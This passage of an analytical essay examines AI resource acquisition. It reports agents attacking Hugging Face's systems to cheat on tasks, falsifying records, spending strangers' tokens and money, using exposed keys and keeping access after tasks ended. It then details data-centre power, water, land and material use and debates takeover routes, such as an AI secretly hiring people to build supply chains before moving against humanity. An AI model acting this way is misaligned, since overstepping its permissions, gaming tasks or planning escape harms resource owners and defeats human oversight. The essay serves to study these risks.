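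One of the leading agents also hoped that Hugging Face's machines might supply the test's target programs. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents looked for such a connection and found none. An agent that valued those machines for their own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

The agents also treated their own running time as a resource. OpenAI had given each one a limited budget, and some agents looked for others with little left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would inform the rest. This suggests that the agents were not pursuing only their own scores. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher told Wijk's team that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

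On 4 July, a few days before the main episode, agents also used the software store so heavily that it stopped working. Nothing in the report suggests that the outage was any agent's goal.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 6 per cent used the main message board and at most about 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent took part. Neither participation rate is the rate for an ordinary agent on an ordinary task, because the agents on the board mostly had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. Also, 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unusually persistent research model.

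The finding about motive also has weak points. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It was one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

### An instrumental goal or an accident of training?

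An agent may take a resource because a person told it to, so investigators have to rule this out before asking what the agent itself was after. A thief who used an agent to mine coins on stolen processors would cause much the same traffic as ROME did. The prompts are the first place to look for such an instruction, and ROME's prompts contained none.

Under the instrumental interpretation, the agent takes something because it predicts that this will help with its task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees early forms of instrumental convergence in OpenAI models that get around their restrictions to complete assigned work.

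On the other reading, training happened to reward this kind of behaviour, and the agent now repeats it whether or not it helps. A scorer that doesn't detect cheating rewards it like any other success, which makes cheating more likely next time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this reading. It reports that during one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some of them received rewards after doing so. Financiarul reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested a similar origin for the Hugging Face attack.

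Both readings can be true of the same agent. Training may have rewarded hunting for missing tools because it often works, and a model that learned the habit this way may now use it with foresight. Showing that training produced the behaviour therefore doesn't refute the instrumental reading. It is better to ask whether an agent takes things only when they are useful to it.

| What the agent took | Resource | Was it useful for the task? |
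|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining capacity | Processor time | No apparent use |
| Test tokens on Sepolia | Money | Yes, to pay the fee |
| $453 of metered service | Money, spent on processor time | Yes, to keep working |
| $31.43 of groceries | Money | No, the user wanted prices |
| Exposed key for county earnings figures | Account access | Possibly, but it did not produce the figures |
| Continued internet access from an isolated environment | Account access | No, the task was over |
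| Hugging Face's systems | Account access | The agents thought so |

The Sepolia payment and the Hugging Face attack fit the instrumental reading best. The attack fits because an agent can take something as a means to an end even when it is wrong about whether the means will work. ROME's mining and the work that the isolated agent continued after its task had ended look more like habits or copied patterns. An agent with a longer-term goal might also build up access for later, consistent with Omohundro's argument for acquiring resources early, but neither report contains evidence of such a goal.

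An experiment could test whether the agent takes resources out of need or habit by changing how useful the resource is. Researchers might run the Sepolia task 200 times and supply a funded wallet in half of the runs. If the agent spent a stranger's tokens in 30 of the 100 runs without the wallet and in none of the 100 with it, it would be taking tokens because it needed them. If it did so in 30 out of 100 runs either way, habit would be the better explanation. Researchers could also offer the agent a resource that it had never encountered in training and that would help only after several more steps. An agent that plans ahead might take it, but one acting on a habit learned from past rewards would have little reason to.

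Training two copies of a model, one with a scorer that never rewards unauthorised acts, would help show where the behaviour comes from. Using tokens with real value would test how much weight the agent gives to the owner's loss. An agent's written reasoning is also useful evidence, but weaker than these comparisons, because a model can write a reason that did not drive its choice.

### What comes within reach first

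A software agent acts by sending text and commands, so the first resources it can reach are those that a password, key or command unlocks. Account access is the easiest to get, because people leave keys and passwords exposed and using one takes seconds. That access gives the agent data, storage and processor time on machines that are already running. An agent with a wallet or payment key can also get money, which is the most widely useful of these resources because it can buy things that no password unlocks.

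Land, power stations and mines are harder to acquire. They take contracts, permits, construction crews and months of work, and many people along the way can refuse. A present-day agent with a coding task would lose more than it gained by seizing a valley, whether or not it cared about the valley. The lack of such seizures is therefore almost no evidence of what a more capable agent would do if these resources were easier to seize.

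The thefts that did happen are also weak evidence about effects on the physical world. ROME diverted processors that Alibaba had already set aside for training. Mining cryptocurrency on them changed what the machines were calculating but required no new building or mine. Codex's $453 could in principle have bought something physical, such as electricity. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would pay for 4,530 kilowatt-hours, or about 520 watts for a year, which is roughly a fifth of one person's average energy use.

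For now, an agent that takes more processor time disturbs the physical world mainly through the machines it runs on. The size of that disturbance depends on how much power, water, land and material those machines need.

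## Power, water, land and materials that computing uses

Data centres, which house most large-scale computing hardware, are the best guide to the power, water, land and materials that computing uses. Because people decide to build them, their growth shows what computing requires, not what an AI would want.

### Power in use now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Consumption grew by 17 per cent that year, and by 50 per cent in data centres built for AI. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

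A steady 55 gigawatts is about 0.3 per cent of human energy use. This is a slight underestimate, because the total counts fuel, and gas and coal power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as waste heat before any electricity reaches a data centre. Compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 55 gigawatts is only about one part in two million, so the heat matters near the buildings but not yet for the planet.

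Better efficiency has not reduced total energy use. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Omohundro's chess robot would use its savings to play more games, and data centre operators have so far similarly used theirs to do more computing.

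The largest sites now draw about as much power as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers these capacities from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The figures exclude cooling, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin of about 2,263 megawatts for 2028. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, although power grows more slowly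 when newer chips do more work per watt.

### The queue in Texas

Builders have asked for far more power than grids can deliver. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (POWER, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026).

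On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and barred any project from moving forward until it was complete. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more the same day, and that Abbott also halted their environmental permits in September. The permits resumed in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

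Such a queue is a list of requests, though people often read it as a forecast. Data centres account for about 427 gigawatts of it, nearly eight times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 127.9 in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 from its current study. Even the top tier equals nearly three-quarters of the record peak. The pause was also a political decision. Abbott cited grid reliability, but the audit also covers tax breaks, water and noise. Texas has plenty of gas, wind and sunlight, but it ran short of the means to deliver power and the willingness to approve more users.

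### Water for a site using 1 gigawatt

Suppose a site's computing hardware draws 1 gigawatt all year, roughly the size of New Carlisle. Fans, pumps and electrical losses would add about a tenth, which the example ignores. The yearly energy is

1 gigawatt × 8,766 hours ≈ 8.8 terawatt-hours

This is 1.8 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025. It also equals the total energy, including fuel, used by 400,000 people at the world average.

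All of this energy becomes heat, which has to leave the building as fast as it arrives. Evaporating a kilogram of water at outdoor temperatures absorbs about 2.45 million joules. To remove all the heat by evaporation, the site would need

10^9 watts ÷ (2.45 × 10^6 joules per kilogram) ≈ 408 kilograms of water per second

or about 35,000 cubic metres a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. That comes to 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

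Most real sites evaporate less. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles the water and energy use of twelve companies' American data centres in 2024. The five companies that run the largest facilities evaporated an average of 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, which would be about 13,000 cubic metres a day for the 1-gigawatt site. Across all twelve companies, the rate ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would be 1,400 to 33,000 cubic metres a day for the same site.

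The cooling equipment accounts for most of the gap. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat leaves a typical data center. Air or liquid carries it away from the processors, a heat exchanger passes it to a second loop of liquid, and an outdoor device releases it. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through a rising stream of air and part of it evaporates. A dry cooler blows outside air over closed pipes without evaporating any water. Many sites rely on outside air for most of the year and add evaporation only on hot days. AI hardware can make this easier, because liquid-cooled chips can tolerate warm coolant. If the coolant can be as warm as 45 °C, a dry cooler can work in air of up to about 40 °C.

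Companies often describe cooling systems as "closed-loop", but these systems can still consume water. The term means only that some of the liquid circulates in sealed pipes, which may carry heat to a tower that evaporates water. Filling the pipes takes comparatively little. Masanet estimates that a 100-megawatt site needs up to 1.5 million litres to fill its chilled-water loop, less than half of what it would evaporate in a day if it removed all its heat by evaporation.

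Yearly averages also obscure peak water use, which matters most to a town. Han and colleagues find that a data centre typically uses 3 to 10 times its average on its peak day, because evaporative cooling starts in hot weather, when everyone else wants water too. The request for a site in Wisconsin is 0.7 million gallons a day (2,600 cubic metres), although its expected average is only 23,000 gallons. A site in Indiana has a reservation for 8 million gallons a day (about 30,000 cubic metres) and may have to run below capacity until new waterworks open in 2031.

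Dry cooling uses less of the town's water but more electricity. One company runs two sites in Nevada, and the mostly dry-cooled one uses 6.4 to 10.2 per cent more energy per unit of computing than the one that relies on evaporation. The same increase at the 1-gigawatt site, including its overheads, would be 70 to 110 megawatts. If the power comes from a station that evaporates water, the station's water use offsets part of the saving. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) notes that this water use may occur in a different river basin, where the site's own water records would not show it.

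The power station can use more water than the data centre. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, within the range Masanet gives for stations that run on fuel, supplying the 1-gigawatt site would evaporate 48,000 cubic metres a day. For hydroelectricity, the figure depends heavily on how much of the reservoir's evaporation is attributed to the electricity. Attributing all of it gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour in one American dataset. Subtracting what the land evaporated before the dam was built, and dividing the rest among electricity, irrigation and other uses, gives 4.3. The site's estimated water use would then be either 2 million or 104,000 cubic metres a day, although the effect on the river would be the same. Choices of method like this one can change an estimate of American data centres' water use by a factor of about 24, so a total is of little use unless it comes with a definition of what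 it counts.

### Land for a site using 1 gigawatt

Averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather, sunny ground receives about 200 watts per square metre. Panels that convert 20 per cent of it deliver 40 watts, so the site would need

10^9 watts ÷ 40 watts per square metre = 25 square kilometres

of panels. Rows need gaps so that they don't shade one another, which roughly doubles the area to 50 square kilometres. Existing large solar farms in the United States take more again, roughly 80 to 90 square kilometres for the same yearly output. Many have older and less efficient panels, dust and heat reduce the yield, and the fenced area includes roads and substations. The site would also need batteries. Running through 14 hours of darkness and weak sun takes 14 gigawatt-hours of storage.

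The data centre itself covers only a few square kilometres, so if it runs on solar power, nearly all the land it needs is for solar panels. Gas turbines need much less land at the site but require wells and pipelines elsewhere. Computing in orbit would need no land for solar panels or gas wells. On Earth, builders have stayed close to cities. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

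The choice of cooling also affects land use. Dry cooling would save up to 35,000 cubic metres of water a day, but the extra 70 to 110 megawatts it needs would require about 2 to 3 square kilometres more solar panels. An agent indifferent to both the river and the land would choose whichever method was cheaper.

### Common elements and concentrated ores

Most of a data centre's mass is steel, concrete, aluminium and copper, while the chips weigh very little. How hard a material is to get depends more on how concentrated it is than on how much of it the Earth contains. The percentages below are shares of the Earth's crust by mass.

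| Material | Use | How common it is | Where supply is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Chips, solar panels | 28% | Solar-grade silicon in China |
| Aluminium | Cables, frames, heat sinks | 8% | Bauxite in Guinea, Australia and China; over half of smelting in China |
| Iron | Steel for buildings and racks | 5% | Ore in Australia and Brazil; over half of steelmaking in China |
| Copper | Wiring, transformers, cooling plates | About 0.006% | Mines in Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of Congo |
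| Gallium | Power electronics | About 0.002% | Nearly all primary production in China |
| Helium | Cooling and leak-testing in chip factories | 5 parts per million of air | Gas fields in the United States, Qatar, Algeria and Russia |

Silicon, aluminium and iron occur in ordinary rock almost everywhere. Industry mines the richest deposits because they take less energy to refine, but a builder with enough energy could use poorer ones. The difficulty with silicon is making it pure enough for chips, which need less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Manufacturers grow the crystals in crucibles made from very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

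A rough calculation shows that copper is different. If the 1-gigawatt site contains 30,000 tonnes of copper, or 30 tonnes per megawatt, miners would have to process 5 million tonnes of typical ore, which is about 0.6 per cent copper, and remove whatever rock lies on top. Ordinary rock holds about 60 grams of copper per tonne, a hundredth as much, so they would have to process 500 million tonnes of it. Grinding rock finely takes around 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so grinding the ore would use 0.075 terawatt-hours, about three days of the site's electricity. Grinding the ordinary rock would use 7.5 terawatt-hours, about ten months' worth, and separating the copper from it would take still more. An agent applying the net-gain test would therefore mine ore bodies first and might never find ordinary rock worth mining.

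Gallium is about as common as lead but hardly ever forms ores of its own. Refiners recover it in small amounts while turning bauxite into aluminium, so its supply depends on equipment at alumina plants and is hard to increase on its own. China has restricted gallium exports since 2023, and the IEA notes that trade restrictions have targeted minerals that advanced power electronics need. Helium comes from the radioactive decay of uranium and thorium, and some natural gas fields trap it. Extracting it from the air is possible but takes far more energy. Qatar ships its helium through the Strait of Hormuz, so a conflict in the Gulf can cut off a large part of the world's supply at once.

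Chip-making also takes ultrapure water, which has had nearly every particle and dissolved salt removed so that it can rinse wafers without leaving residue. A large factory may use tens of thousands of cubic metres a day, as much as the 1-gigawatt site at full evaporation, though it can clean and reuse much of it. During the 2021 drought, Taiwan's government stopped irrigation over large areas of farmland while the chip factories kept running. Han and colleagues cite one large technology company whose suppliers account for over 99 per cent of its water footprint.

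Chip-making is more concentrated than the mining of any of these materials except gallium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A gigawatt data centre in Indiana therefore disturbs not only Indiana, which supplies its power and cooling, but also Chile, where its copper is mined, and Taiwan, where its chips are made.

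### Effects near the sites

Air pollution is the most reliably measured local effect, because of data from one site. Colossus 2 draws power from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports 69 turbines there by August 2026, mostly trailer-mounted units that the state treats as temporary. Only 14 had catalytic filters for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles.

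*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite readings from 2026 with those for the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines rose by about half relative to nearby areas. None of 655 other US urban locations had such an anomalous rise. The increase was downwind of the turbines and grew as more of them arrived. Two older power stations in the area would have had to emit about 75 times what they did to cause it. About 116,000 people live in the most affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, which had no say in authorising the turbines.

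The turbines' emissions are less certain. Qiang and colleagues estimate 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July, based on the turbine models, their running time and standard emission rates. Gauld and colleagues infer 870 kilograms an hour since February from the satellite images, after correcting for the instrument's tendency to underestimate emissions from known power stations. Even without that correction, their estimate is 489 kilograms an hour. The lower estimate agrees with the amount of gas delivered to the site, but only if the turbines run as cleanly as similar units did in tests. The lower estimate is about 5 times the limit for the permanent, filtered turbines that SpaceXAI plans there, and the higher is about 19 times the limit.

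Qiang and colleagues use their lower figure to calculate 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80 per cent of them outside Mississippi. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, there would be about 18. Neither estimate includes asthma from nitrogen dioxide or any effect of ozone.

The filters cut a turbine's nitrogen oxides by roughly nine-tenths. Over 30 years they would prevent harm worth about one and a half times their cost, but they would cost more than the harm they prevent if the turbines stayed only temporarily or if only harm within Mississippi were counted. The turbines' owner doesn't pay for the harm nitrogen dioxide does to neighbours' lungs, so the pollution can continue even when preventing it would cost less than the harm. An indifferent AI would also have no reason to fit the filters unless somebody made it pay.

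Researchers have much better figures for how much water data centres take from rivers and aquifers than for what happens to the water afterwards. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that the local watershed loses 70 to 90 per cent of the water withdrawn for evaporative cooling, whereas homes return most of the water they use through drains. It also puts 43 per cent of the world's data centres in areas of high water stress. Han and colleagues found from an Iowa water utility's accounts that a data centre was its largest customer in both 2024 and 2025. Attributing a falling water table to such a customer would require daily figures for each site, but operators mostly publish yearly company-wide totals. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 Texas projects for permission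 to publish their energy and water use, and that six had agreed by 3 December.

A site can also cool itself by pumping river water through its heat exchangers and returning it warmer, instead of evaporating it. Few data centres do this now. The 1-gigawatt site would warm a flow of 48 cubic metres per second, about three-quarters of the Thames at London, by 1 × 10^9 ÷ (48,000 × 4,186) ≈ 5 °C, which is enough to harm many cold-water fish.

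Habitat loss follows more directly from the land figures. Clearing a forest for the buildings removes a few square kilometres of habitat, whereas a solar field of 50 to 90 square kilometres can remove or break up far more, depending on what grew there before and what the operator allows to grow between the rows. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the gas-power projects planned beside American data centres. We can't tell from the area cleared how many animals lived there or whether they found somewhere else to live.

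### Which inputs run short first

Power equipment and chips are already in short supply. Kauf lists six bottlenecks for new data centres, and four of them concern electricity: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Electricity ranks first here because chips can be sent to any site that has power, but a site without power can't use them. Installing gas turbines on site only partly solves the problem, since turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025 and a reliable private supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre's demand.

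Water may rise in the ranking. Han and colleagues cite a consultancy's projection that within five years water will matter more than access to power in choosing sites. Newton County, Georgia, has already failed to meet a request for 6 million gallons a day. Still, a builder who is refused water can usually switch to dry cooling, while electricity has no such substitute. The lower half of the ranking is based more on judgement about mines and trade than on measured shortages.

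| Rank | Input | When it runs short | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid connections, transformers and turbines | Now | Permits, power lines and factory capacity |
| 2 | Memory and advanced chips | Now, for memory until at least the end of 2027 | A few specialised factories |
| 3 | Water on the hottest days | Now in some towns | Treatment works, pipes and local sources, which can take 20 years to add |
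| 4 | Gallium and helium | Within months if a main exporter stops | A few producing countries |
| 5 | Copper | Perhaps in the 2030s | Rich ore, and the decade or more it takes to open a mine |
| 6 | Land for solar power | Only locally | Competing uses and distance from the grid |
| 7 | Iron, aluminium and raw silicon | No shortage in sight | Energy for refining |

This order applies to people who buy from existing suppliers and wait for permits. The top two rows would limit an AI much less if it could make its own turbines and chips and nobody could refuse it. Rich copper ore would then be one of the first things it ran short of.

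## Which surroundings machines depend on and which they can do without

Computing hardware can do without most of what keeps living things alive. For example, a data centre that loses its water supply can switch to dry cooling. An AI could therefore ruin much of the living world before it harmed its own machines. The factories and power stations that make and power the hardware can't do without as much, and for now all of these depend on people.

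### What living things and machines need

| Condition | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Most need about 0 to 45 °C | Many processors run at 80 °C or more inside, but need something cooler around them |
| Oxygen | People and animals need it constantly | Chips don't need it; engines and turbines that burn fuel do |
| Liquid water | All need it | Optional for cooling, essential to present chip factories |
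| Clean air | Smoke, ozone and fine particles harm lungs and leaves | Salt, sulphur gases and dust corrode or clog equipment |
| Soil | Nearly all land plants need it | Any firm ground will do |
| Stable weather | Crops need the right seasons | Storms, floods and hail break panels and power lines |
| Sunlight | Plants need it, and most animals depend on plants | Solar panels need it; other power stations don't |

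Published temperature limits for hardware look narrow. According to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*, ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommended in 2021 that servers take in air at 18 to 27 °C. The strictest of the four main equipment classes can run in air of 15 to 32 °C, and the most tolerant in air of 5 to 45 °C. Berkeley Lab's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* (2015) explains that manufacturers design equipment to function anywhere in its class's wider range, while the recommended range gives high reliability and the lowest power use.

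Liquid cooling loosens these limits. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, its Rubin servers take in coolant at 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C with no loss of performance, and the room around them can be as warm as summer air. A person could not survive for long in water that hot. Munis (2026) covered the design in *Nvidia says its new data center design will fix AI’s water problem*. The performance figures are NVIDIA's own, and the company acknowledges that sites in some climates may still need refrigeration for about 1 per cent of the year.

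Hardware is more vulnerable to what the air carries. Sulphur gases react with silver and copper, and the corrosion can cut a thin conductor or connect two that should stay apart. Salt dust draws moisture from the air and then conducts electricity. Water that condenses on a circuit board can short it, while very dry air lets static charge build up. ASHRAE's *Data Centers and Telecommunication Facilities* gives several reasons why contamination has become a bigger concern, including smaller circuits, lead-free solder and the use of outside air for cooling. Its survey of data centres found that silver's corrosion rate predicts hardware failures much better than copper's, which engineers had relied on before. ASHRAE's 2021 guidelines set different recommended humidity ranges for clean and polluted air.

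Oxygen contributes to corrosion, so some hardware does better without it. In 2018 Microsoft filled a container of servers with dry nitrogen, sealed it and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland. When the company raised it two years later, the servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of a similar group on land. The nitrogen, the steady temperature and the absence of people bumping into things may all have helped. But a site powered by gas turbines still needs oxygen to burn the fuel.

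Machines can tolerate some conditions that they don't need. Servers can run in nitrogen, for example, but this gives an AI no reason to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it can fill a container with nitrogen instead. Tolerance matters mainly for by-products. If a by-product harms animals and plants but not machines, an AI indifferent to that harm has no reason of its own to stop producing it.

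### Cold and the least energy a computation can use

Cold surroundings could eventually make computing much cheaper, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information and that minimum rises with temperature. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the least energy this takes is

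E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, it is 2.9 × 10^-23 joules, a hundredth as much.

Reversible computing, which never discards information, could in principle avoid this minimum, according to *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the physical limits on very large computers. But even a reversible computer would have to erase some bits to correct errors and take in new observations.

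Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't lower the total energy needed to erase a bit. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move 1 joule of heat from 3 kelvin to surroundings at 300 kelvin, so each erased bit would use at least 100 × 2.9 × 10^-23 joules in total, the same as the minimum at 300 kelvin. The total falls only if the computer's surroundings are already cold.

Very cold places also make it hard to get rid of heat. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, but radiation falls with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 3 kelvin radiates a hundred million times less. A computer at 3 kelvin could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin, but only about a millionth as many per second for each square metre of radiator. An AI with a fixed store of energy and no deadline might accept the slower rate, but one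 in a hurry would not. No place on Earth is nearly that cold. The high Antarctic plateau averages about 220 kelvin, which lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit by only 27 per cent.

Present chips are so far from the limit that this saving would not matter. NVIDIA's H100, a processor introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one discards 16 bits, for which the minimum at 300 kelvin is 4.6 × 10^-20 joules. The chip uses about 15 million times that, though the comparison is rough because real circuits erase many more bits in intermediate steps. Switching a single transistor takes very roughly 10^-16 joules, about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Newer chips are closer to the limit, but not by enough to change the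 conclusion.

For now, cold weather saves energy on cooling but hardly any on the computing itself. Cooling once used up to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity, according to NVIDIA, but modern sites have cut most of that. If the 1-gigawatt site needed an extra 100 megawatts for cooling, and moving it to a polar coast eliminated all of that, the move would save about $88 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if electricity at the polar site cost one cent more per kilowatt-hour, powering the computing hardware would cost about $88 million more a year, cancelling the saving. The price and availability of power therefore usually determine the location, and cooling matters when choosing between sites with similar power.

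### What still depends on people

Data centres need constant human labour. People balance the grid, deliver fuel, replace failed pumps and repair lines after storms. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, therefore argues in a blog post that an AI which suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on the few specialised companies that make advanced chips. Much of those companies' knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

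The AI Impacts post replies to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. It considers whether the AI could learn to do all the work itself. The AI might, but it would have to test every step first or risk its future on untested skills. Capable robot hands would help a great deal but wouldn't be enough, since most people have capable hands and still can't make a processor. Practising in secret would also be difficult, because it would be much easier for people to notice an AI running a chip factory than to tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals.

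The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals, but as AI Impacts points out, an AI without them would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

One reader commented that the post overlooks obvious ways to soften the problem, and running chips in batches shows how much these can help. Suppose the AI needs only a tenth of the world's existing processors, and each lasts six years in use. If it ran them in ten successive batches, they would last 60 years. Spares age in storage, so the actual total would be lower, but still far longer than six years. Owners also often retire hardware because something better is available, which is partly why ASHRAE gives computing equipment a typical life of only three to five years, compared with 15 to 20 for a building's power and cooling systems.

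Power is the tighter limit. Without operators, many grids would fail within hours or days, and a gas-fired site would stop soon after its fuel supply did. Solar panels and batteries could keep a smaller site running for years with little attention. An AI that prepared a few such sites and a stock of spare parts would have decades to learn the remaining skills. It would still need some robots from the start, because nobody would be left to replace failed parts.

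Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the argument from dependence in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think dependence on people would only delay the danger, because they expect an AI to build its own supply chains before it moves against anyone. It might begin by hiring people for small, separate tasks that arouse no suspicion, and continue until it controlled enough manufacturing to do without people.

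The two positions are closer than they seem, because AI Impacts grants that an AI could become self-sufficient and claims only that this would take time and be visible. Both imply that the AI has reason to protect the people it still needs, mainly engineers, miners, grid workers and whoever feeds them. That reason disappears once robots can do all of this work, including making more robots.

### Lovelock's case that machines would keep the Earth alive

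An AI that no longer needed human workers might still need the rest of the living world. James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable, took this view in his 2019 book *Novacene*. In an extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), he predicts "cyborgs", electronic beings far more intelligent than people. He thinks people need not fear them because "initially at least" they will need the whole organic world to keep the Earth cool.

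Living things remove carbon dioxide from the air and bury part of it, as in the chalk cliffs of southern England, which are made of the shells of tiny sea algae. Without this removal, the gas would trap far more heat. Lovelock, in *Gaia’s Fever*, another extract from the book, gives 47 °C as the highest average surface temperature at which any life could continue on an ocean planet. Above that, he argues, evaporating seawater would trap still more heat until the Earth became like Venus, and "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment".

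A limit of 47 °C is too low for chips, because NVIDIA's coolant is already hotter than that when it leaves the servers. A site in 47 °C air would need hotter coolant or a refrigerator, since heat flows only from hot to cold, but engineers could supply either. Lovelock is more convincing about what might follow. If the oceans turned to steam hot and dense enough to dissolve rock, as he describes, no ordinary machine would survive outdoors.

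Lovelock, however, thinks it very unlikely that the whole surface will reach anything like 47 °C in the imaginable future. He worries more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the Earth's natural cooling. The Sun is brightening by only about 1 per cent every 100 million years, so an AI that planned for the next thousand years would have little reason to preserve forests against a brighter Sun, although it might still value them as insurance against such accidents.

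A large automated industry could also cool the planet another way, by putting a reflective haze into the upper atmosphere. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there, and the resulting haze reflected enough sunlight to cool the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. The industry would have to keep replacing the haze, which would not remove carbon dioxide. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, Lovelock expected the cyborgs to use other kinds of geoengineering as well as organic life. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* adds that he wondered whether they would stay on Earth at all, and whether electronic light collectors might replace photosynthesis.

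By the net-gain test, then, the living world's cooling is worth as much to an indifferent AI as the resources its cheapest replacement would require. This could protect the living world for a long time if replacements were unreliable or needed a lot of resources. Even then, it would protect only the organisms that do the cooling, mainly ocean algae, forests and soil microbes. Elephants and people contribute very little to it.

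### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue, to the contrary, that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if nobody, including the AI, intended it. They call this substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material a system runs on. Unlike instrumental convergence, which concerns what an agent plans, their argument concerns which machine parts survive and multiply. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the argument to AI systems extensive enough to form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, so it doesn't apply to today's data centres.

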